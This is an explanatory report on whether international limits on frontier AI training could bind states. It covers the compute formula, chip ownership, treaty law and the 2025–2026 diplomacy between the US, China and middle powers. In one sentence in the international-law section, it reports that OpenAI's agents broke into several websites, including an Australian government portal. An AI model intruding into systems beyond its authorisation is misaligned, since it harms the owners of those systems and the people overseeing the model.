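# Unilateral control over compute and data, and the prospects for binding international limits on frontier AI training

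## Training compute, data, and what makes a limit binding

On 19 November 2026, US President Donald Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of artificial intelligence (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, were due to discuss AI later that day and settle the details of a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

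The most capable AI systems are produced by very large training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting a model's internal numbers until it predicts its training material well. Few organisations can afford one. Most of the chips are in one country, a handful of firms own them, and that country's government claims the right to decide alone how far its companies may go. Other governments, lawyers and some developers want an international limit on frontier training, meaning training intended to produce a model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones that exist. Whether such a limit could bind anyone depends first on which resource it would measure and who holds that resource.

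### Training compute and its formula

Most proposals would cap training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. For an ordinary language model a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A token is a word or a piece of one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. The factor of 6 is the sum of the operations per parameter per token in two passes over the text. On the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, using each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 operations. On the backward pass, the training program works out how to change each parameter to improve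 the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly above the 10^24 FLOP cap in one proposed treaty. Nvidia's H100, the chip commonly used for such comparisons, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a thousand H100s would finish the job in about five weeks.

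A cap on training compute limits the product of model size and training data, so it also caps the data for a model of a given size. Developers can still choose how to divide the compute between the two. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train the 100-billion-parameter model on up to about 1.7 trillion tokens, or a 10-billion-parameter model on ten times as much text.

The rule is only approximate. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N has to mean the active parameters. The formula also misses compute used in later stages of training, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. And D counts tokens without measuring their quality. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly published model, does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly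 90 times fewer parameters, and credits this to careful pruning and selection of the training data. Although the comparison covers only some benchmarks, it is a reason not to treat a compute cap as a cap on ability, since better data can raise a model's performance while C stays the same.

### Why outsiders can count chips but not data

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes. A few firms design and sell these chips. Their design, fabrication, sale, and shipment across borders all leave records, and so does their heavy electricity use.

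The research institute Epoch AI, which publishes the most detailed open estimates, works from those records. Its *AI Chip Owners* starts with the revenue that sellers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom book when they deliver hardware. Epoch AI converts this revenue into chip counts, divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and reports a median and a range. It adds different kinds of chips together by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on that measure, so a million TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

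None of this works for data. The 2 trillion tokens in the worked example would take up about 8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Copying them costs almost nothing, leaves the original in place and does not appear in customs records. Many companies keep valuable datasets to themselves, but outsiders cannot tally how much data a company has, and nobody can take back a copy once it has left the company. A chip, by contrast, can be used by only one lab at a time, so proposals for a limit restrict data indirectly, through the machines that process it.

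The chip count also has gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. Outsiders can say with fair confidence how much computing power exists and roughly which companies bought it, but they are much less sure where the last few per cent went.

### Who holds the world's AI computing power

Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, published in October 2026, is that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is still growing. It was 78% of the computing power that buyers acquired in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same estimate (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the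 computing power, because it depends more on weaker chips, partly as a result of US export rules.

Other counts show a similar pattern. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* puts the two countries' combined share of global computing power at 90%, compared with about 82% in Epoch AI's figures. The lower number is safer to use because its method is published. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, finds that only three of the sixty largest AI data centres, finished or under construction, are in China.

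American firms build data centres abroad, so the location of compute does not always show who owns it. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any computing power they rent abroad. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would raise the Chinese share to around 8%.

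Many of the leading developers own little of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them had at work in December 2025, for research, training and serving customers together:

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
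| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

According to Epoch AI's median estimates, all Chinese companies together held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, which is roughly what OpenAI alone used. A limit on the very largest runs would therefore need the consent of few governments, but without American consent it would leave most of the world's capacity outside the limit. A low limit would need the consent of many more governments, because the run in the worked example needs only a thousand chips for five weeks, and a great many companies and universities across many countries could obtain that many.

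A count of chips also does not measure how much training takes place. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top developers together probably accounted for under half. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, place advertisements or serve cloud customers. OpenAI itself used about half of its compute in 2025 to answer users. In 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments and comparatively little for the final training runs that a cap would measure.

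### Treaty, promise, statute, contract

Governments and companies can take on a limit in four legal forms, and news reports often run them together.

A treaty creates duties that its parties owe to one another, and it does not bind states that have not joined. Parties must perform the treaty in good faith, and they cannot excuse a breach by citing their domestic law. If one party commits a serious breach, the others may suspend or end the treaty.

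A political commitment is a public promise that creates no legal duty. APEC leaders made one when they adopted an initiative on AI at their 2025 summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, a year before the Shenzhen summit. Regan (2025) notes in *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit* that decisions at Gyeongju were non-binding. A government that breaks such a promise may lose some credibility, but other governments gain no legal claim against it.

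Police and courts enforce domestic law, which binds the people and firms under one state's authority. It doesn't create obligations to other states, and the body that made it can repeal it. US export rules on chips are domestic law, even though they have effects abroad.

Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, a few cloud companies could in principle set contractually binding limits on frontier training through their terms of service, with no government involved. But the cloud companies could loosen those limits when the contracts came up for renewal, and they would have a financial reason to do so because they earn more by renting out more computing power.

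A *binding limit* here means a cap on training that states accept as a legal duty, with a way to check compliance and a consequence for breach. Lawyers' use of "binding" requires only the duty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is legally binding but has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. Parties to the Antarctic Treaty, by contrast, allow unannounced inspections of their research stations, as Silja Vöneky, a professor of law at Freiburg, points out in the Sonntagsblatt interview *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*.

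No treaty of either sort exists for high-risk AI, which Vöneky considers unusual among dangerous technologies. She does not think legal drafting is the obstacle, and says lawyers can turn an agreed red line into rules once the political will is there. Some years ago, Pope Francis and The Elders, a group of former political leaders, called for a binding AI treaty. LawAI, a legal research institute, observed at the time that these calls did not say which activities a treaty should control, while non-binding arrangements were already well advanced. At least one draft treaty now includes a number, but non-binding arrangements are still well advanced.

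### What international law requires without a treaty

A state is free to do what no rule of international law prohibits. The classic statement of this principle is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice found that international law has no general rule limiting how heavily a state may arm itself, only the limits that the state has accepted. If that is so for weapons, it is hard to see where a general rule on the size of training runs would come from. A government therefore breaks no law by refusing to cap its companies' training.

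This freedom has limits. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farms and forests in the American state of Washington, and the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be the source of serious injury of that kind to another. Later cases widened this into a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious cross-border harm that a state knows about or ought to foresee. A state that takes those steps has met the duty even if harm follows.

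Just Security, a forum for lawyers on security questions, has published the view that existing international law already applies to AI. For instance, the ban on intervening in another state's affairs covers a government that uses AI to sway a foreign election or direct a cyberattack on critical services. Vöneky also draws on human rights law, which requires states to protect the right to life as well as respect it. She reads this as a duty to regulate massive risks even when their probability is low or unclear.

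*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, by Harold Koh and Beatrice Walton (September 2026), argues that public warnings from the heads of AI companies require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh, the State Department's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, has also described an approach that need not wait for a treaty conference. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, he belongs to a group of experts who issued statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations, each with more than 100 signatures. The United Nations has since quoted the group's work, and the group plans to turn to AI. Koh reasons that governments tend to accept legal norms once somebody declares them firmly.

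Law this general may not be able to restrain training at all. Even the Just Security piece calls enforcement mechanisms "notoriously scarce". The larger problem is what the rules cover and require. A ban on intervention concerns what a state does with a finished system. A duty of care requires reasonable steps, but two governments can disagree in good faith about whether 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP is reasonable. Human rights treaties mainly protect people under a state's own jurisdiction, so they are an awkward basis for what the United States owes to people in Indonesia.

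In 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks online, broke into several websites, including an Australian government portal, Daily Sabah reports. To hold the United States responsible, Australia would have to show serious harm, and that American authorities knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable steps. One intrusion into a portal would probably not meet these conditions. Even the preliminary question of whether the company, the state or both should pay for cross-border damage is insufficiently settled, according to Vöneky. General law might one day support a claim after a disaster, but states would have to agree on any numerical limit that applies beforehand.

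### Three meanings of "unilateral"

Because the law leaves so much to each state's choice, governments and companies now act mostly unilaterally on frontier AI. "Unilateral" covers three quite different kinds of conduct, and arguments about whether unilateral control helps or hurts the chances of a treaty often shift between them.

*Refusal* means declining to accept outside limits on one's own AI development. Trump's statement in Shenzhen is a refusal, though his next words, "we won't allow that to happen", go further. The United States may stay out of any treaty, but it has no legal power to stop other states from concluding one. Its practical power is greater because of where the chips are located.

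*Denial* means unilaterally keeping chips, data or models from others. In the week of the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. According to experts cited in WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026), this closed a loophole that had given China access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. The American position that week therefore combined refusal and denial.

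*Self-restraint* means slowing or stopping one's own development without a binding duty to do so. For example, a company might halt a training run because its safeguards are not ready, while its competitors carry on.

Suppose a government bans the export of advanced chips on the grounds that fewer chips abroad will mean fewer dangerous models. Whether the ban counts as denial or self-restraint depends on whose training it slows. It slows training abroad, while the exporting country's own developers go on as before, perhaps with more chips to choose from. The ban is therefore denial, even though the country's chipmakers lose sales and the safety motive may be sincere. If the government also held its own developers to the same ceiling, it would be practising denial and self-restraint at once. If a group of states had agreed on a cap and refused chips only to countries that would not accept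 it, the same export controls would be part of enforcing a binding limit.

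## What governments claim and what they have agreed to

American officials have rejected international rules on AI at least four times since the start of 2025. The first time was that February, when delegates from more than 100 countries met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains hardly any rules. It covers only civil uses of AI and does not cap training. Its signatories, including China, agreed that AI should be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy. The United States and Britain did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*. British officials complained that the text was vague on global governance and did not cover national security in enough depth. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that excessive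 regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, says that too many of the AI proposals from the UN, the G7 and similar groups are burdensome or vague, and that Chinese companies have influenced some of them. It calls for American diplomats to argue inside these bodies for rules that favour innovation and American values, and does not propose leaving them.

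Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, went further at the UN Security Council that September, saying the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control or global governance of AI. The same week, Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with a verification system built on AI. The administration evidently accepted, in principle, international checks on another dangerous technology while rejecting them for AI.

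The fourth refusal is Trump's "globalist regulation" speech in Shenzhen, in which he also opposed "anything to control or stifle SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general since September 2026, so the term covers today's chatbots as well as what researchers call superintelligence, systems that far exceed human ability. Trump did acknowledge that the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management, Anews reported.

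### Which American objections a treaty could meet

Trump and his officials have given four reasons for refusing, and a treaty could answer some of them more easily than others.

One objection to binding limits is that they could slow economic growth. Trump told the APEC leaders that SI "is unleashing extraordinary prosperity and growth", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, and Vance had made much the same case in Paris. This objection would hold even if every other country complied fully with an agreement, because a limit might still cost money. The amount would depend on how much of the growth comes from ever larger training runs and how much from wider use of existing models, which Trump's remark did not distinguish.

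In an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, broadcast shortly before the Shenzhen trip, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" but opposed rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He also said that if America did not have the technology, China would, and that China had no guardrails (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). This fear of falling behind is an objection to a limit that binds American developers but not Chinese ones, and it has much less force against a limit that binds both and lets each country check the other's compliance.

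The third reason is sovereignty. On the day Xi arrived for talks at the White House in September 2026, Trump posted that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026)). The idea is that prosecutors at the US Department of Justice (DOJ) can deal with whatever American companies do wrong. But prosecutors mostly act after the harm is done, and they have little power over a laboratory in Shanghai. The sovereignty argument would also rule out treaties the United States has already accepted. States join treaties by consent, and under the New START treaty of 2010 the United States accepted a cap on its own deployed nuclear warheads and let Russian inspectors onto its bases. Trump himself said before the Shenzhen summit that he expected to discuss denuclearisation with Xi and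 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin.

The last reason, distrust of international bodies, counts against a UN agency, but two governments can agree on a limit without one, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missiles in 1972.

The refusal in Shenzhen therefore ruled out more than most of the reasons for it justify. A limit negotiated directly with China, with reliable checks, would largely address three of those reasons, though not the argument about growth. This suggests that an American government could change course without contradicting everything it has said. Such a limit may still be unlikely, since governments often hold positions more firmly than their stated reasons require.

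American officials have also signed mild texts. At a meeting of G7 digital ministers in May 2026, they joined the other members in acknowledging "certain risks" from AI, including misuse, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister at those talks, said it would have been "highly ambitious" to expect very precise action from the United States. The Americans had not agreed at the start that AI's energy use needed discussion, and she counted it as progress that they later did.

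### What China asks for and what it has not offered

Chinese leaders have asked for global rules on AI since at least October 2023, when their government published its Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative claims an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI, and it opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. These objections are aimed at efforts to deny countries access to the technology, above all American chip controls.

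In July 2025 Beijing added an action plan and a proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Xi took the proposal to the APEC summit in Gyeongju that autumn. He said the organisation could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

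In these texts, the Chinese government calls for wider access to AI but not for a ceiling on the largest models. Making the technology a public good means spreading it, and a programme of partnerships would make more computing power and better models widely available. A government can consistently want both wide access to ordinary models and a ceiling on the largest ones.

Xi's language on safety is stronger than Trump's. He said at the White House in September 2026 that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the remarks reflected growing concern inside China about whether either government could contain the technology. Trump claimed in his post of the same day that leaving AI where it was "is China's position also". Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*,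 an Albanian-language news report, likewise says that both governments have dismissed calls to slow development. A brief press report and a claim by the American president are thin evidence that China refuses to slow development. But China's conduct also suggests a refusal, since it joined neither of the two international appeals on frontier AI that other governments launched that autumn.

Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, told an audience in New York that China missed the industrial revolution, went through more than a century of humiliation and unequal treaties as a result, and has "absolutely no intention of missing it again" (Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

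Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is wrong about Chinese domestic law. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, companies must train on lawfully obtained data. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. American federal law has no equivalent. But the measures do not cap training compute or apply to models not offered to the public in China, so a Chinese laboratory could carry out the largest training run in history for internal use without breaking them.

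There appears to be no public Chinese offer to cap the country's own training. Neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 plan contains one, and the plan encourages governments to build more computing infrastructure. Chinese officials may have raised the idea in private. Publicly proposing a high ceiling would have required little sacrifice from China. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a ceiling near the size of the largest American runs would restrict American developers first. One possible reason China has not proposed one is that any ceiling might later keep Chinese firms in second place. Another is that a credible ceiling would bring foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. The Chinese government has not said which of these matters more, if either does.

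### The September dialogue and its two names

American and Chinese officials began preparing formal talks on AI in the summer of 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met his Chinese counterpart in New York on 20 September, four days before the White House summit. He said afterwards that they were setting up a "U.S.-China AI Dialogue". The United States had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other, and it wanted a shared view of "common goals, and common threats".

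The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists three points from it. The two governments would call the technology "super intelligence", hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on its risks and benefits (with the next meeting by November), and open a channel for communicating about SI incidents.

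The Chinese and American accounts match on substance but differ on the name. Both governments said on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, The Express Tribune reported. According to the American account, both sides had adopted the new term, but Reuters reported that Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it.

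The two governments used different names for the subject of the same talks. The difference is harmless for a series of meetings, but it would be a problem for a binding limit, because a treaty has to define what it covers. The term "incident" is no clearer. Berkowitz notes that the White House did not explain which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese server, that would presumably qualify. A training run that produced a model with unexpected abilities but did no damage might not, although a government worried about a rival's breakthrough would want to hear about that most.

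Before the summit, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, had predicted this result, a hotline whose usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it. Commentators compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The real hotline between Washington and Moscow, agreed in June 1963, limited no weapons. A treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests followed within two months, but diplomats had been negotiating over tests for years. In 2026 the two governments at the summit were not holding any comparable negotiations on AI training in public.

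### What the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned listeners to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

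Trump and Xi then met for about an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year after Beijing in May and Washington in September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes fresh friction at the time over American limits on advanced chips, the latest of which was three days old.

Bessent made the main result on AI public the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). He said both that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much narrower, because it would let software choose targets in an operation that a general had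 approved, which the first would seem to forbid. Without a joint text, it is impossible to tell which version Xi accepted.

There was a precedent in November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As Bessent describes it, the new agreement extends that principle to military operations generally, which is a considerable step if both governments mean it. Either way, it covers how armed forces use a finished system and does not restrict the training that produces it. Bessent also separated the two, saying that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military agreement and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

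Trump described a second result in an interview with NBC, saying he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what a minimal basis meant, he said they had not got into definitions. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reported the remarks, crediting Reuters. "Guardrails" could mean tests before release, the incident channel, the military understanding or something new. Still, the remarks are a change of tone from September, when Trump said before his meeting with Xi that he wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was.

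### A call for an agency from the middle powers

Other governments produced their own texts while the two largest powers talked to each other. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the most widely supported one on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that rapid development poses "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". Støre said the initiative responded to concerns raised by AI companies' own representatives, and he compared the body he had in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites (News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)).

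Twenty-two leaders endorsed the text at its launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Spain, South Africa and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). South Korea was also missing. The text stayed open for others to join. By the end of October, more than 30 political leaders had backed a call for an international AI agency, presumably the same call, according to a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

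The signatories want AI companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

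The appeal binds nobody, although some news reports described it as a call for binding measures and the signatories do want testing to be mandatory. "Explore" is a weak verb, and the appeal sets no thresholds and no date. It also does not ask outright for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* pointed out. The thresholds it envisages come closest to a limit, but a capability threshold takes effect once tests show what a model can do, which is usually after most of its training. The states would then meet, and the appeal leaves open whether they could order anyone to stop.

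The IAEA comparison also makes the plan look somewhat stronger than it is. Most of the agency's inspections are based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which nearly all states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, so inspectors can check whether states are meeting a legal obligation. The Finnish and Norwegian text would create an inspectorate, or begin discussions about one, before anybody has agreed on the obligation it would check.

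### Singapore's framework convention

Balakrishnan came closer to proposing a treaty when he told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that governments must "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, similarly called for a common international legal framework.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general principles and creates institutions, leaving numerical limits to later agreements. The usual model is the UN climate convention of 1992, which gave its parties a forum and duties to report. Industrialised countries accepted binding numerical targets for their emissions only with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Reluctant governments can join a framework convention early because joining commits them to little, but they can then stay in it and refuse the limits, as the United States did when it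 declined to ratify Kyoto. If AI treaties followed the climate timetable, a convention signed in 2028 would produce its first caps around 2033.

Singapore's minister does not want a general stop. "It is too late to call for a halt," he said, citing the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He asked instead for "clear limits" on what autonomous systems may do, rigorous tests before release, and ways to intervene when systems go wrong. A later protocol could still cap training, since a framework's members can add almost anything they agree on, but nothing in the speech suggests that Singapore has such a protocol in mind.

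### Who signed the Paris Call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered governments and companies for a remote meeting on 9 November 2026, which led to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The list that the Canadian prime minister's office gave, as reproduced in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), names:

- the leaders of six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
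- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- four non-governmental organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri

The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit. Japan's position is less clear, because Global News counts it among the first endorsers but it is not on the Canadian list. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, spoke after the meeting about technical cooperation and said states could take different approaches to monitoring models (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, also took part, but Britain is not on the list either.

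The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warning of threats and build in ways to shut their systems down. Governments and companies would jointly create a public repository of non-sensitive results from risk assessments, in a standard format so that readers can compare models. They also declared that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That statement contradicts the American position fairly directly, and three American firms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it ten days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen.

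The French announcement contained neither a timetable nor penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacks any means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the content, but that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work". That may be too pessimistic about the repository, since a common format would make silence or evasion easier to spot even if nobody could punish it. But it is a fair judgement on the promises about shutdown, which outsiders cannot test unless a company gives them access.

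### Legal form and effect on training

One AI treaty does exist among these countries, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States signed it under Biden in September 2024, and Canada signed it during the Paris summit of February 2025. The convention legally binds only the states that ratify it, and it generally exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. China's domestic rules contain much the same exemption. Both the convention and China's rules regulate AI at the point of release, so they don't cover the training stage, where a cap would apply.

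| Item | Form | Does it limit training? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Legal duty for states that ratify | No |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | Political commitment | No |
| G7 digital text (May 2026) | Political commitment | No |
| US–China dialogue (September 2026) | Talks | No |
| US–China incident channel (September 2026) | Political commitment | No |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Political commitment, on Bessent's account | No, it concerns use |
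| "Minimal" guardrails (November 2026) | Talks | Undefined |
| Finnish–Norwegian call (September 2026) | Political commitment to explore an agency | No, though thresholds could lead there |
| Singapore's framework convention (September 2026) | Idea for a treaty, no text | Only through a later protocol |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Political commitment by states and companies | No |

### The next dates

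Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to Reuters, their pending business is tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The incident channel may come up, but nobody has announced a negotiation on AI training.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set a longer deadline on 24 November, when he asked countries to develop a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). He cannot force them to do so, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press the request.

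Several meetings fall inside that year. Burnham wants AI near the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 in 2027. The next global AI summit is due in Geneva in June, and LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to arrive with agreed red lines and to offer access to their combined markets as leverage. The United States will hold the G7 presidency in 2027, so the government that most firmly rejects global rules will have a large say in what that group discusses.

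## Control of computing power through export rules

The United States can block the sale of a chip even when no American company makes, sells or ships it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, does this through its Export Administration Regulations. In November 2026, BIS extended the regulations from chip sales to the rental of computing power in other countries.

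### How American rules follow a chip abroad

A state's laws normally cover its own territory, citizens and companies. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaches further by attaching its rules to goods. A chip exported from the United States stays under American rules permanently, so a later owner may need a licence to send it to a third country or transfer it to a new user in the same country.

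TSMC makes most leading AI chips in Taiwan, so many of them never enter the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls these chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made chip counts as American for licensing purposes if certain American software or technology went directly into making it, or if the factory depends on equipment derived from such technology. All leading-edge factories depend on such equipment, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, extended the foreign direct product rule to chips bound for "any location worldwide". BIS has kept that worldwide scope, according to National Law Review (2026), and a chip stays covered after it is built into a foreign-made server.

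Other governments have disputed such claims before. In 1982 the Reagan administration barred European firms from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this broke international law, and Washington dropped the ban within months. With chips, companies have a strong practical reason to comply, because a firm that ignores BIS can lose its supply of Nvidia hardware and American design software, which often have no equivalent. Export lawyers call such a step in the supply chain a chokepoint, because so few suppliers control it that one government or firm can block it.

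BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. BIS controls chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they pack that performance into a small area, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025).

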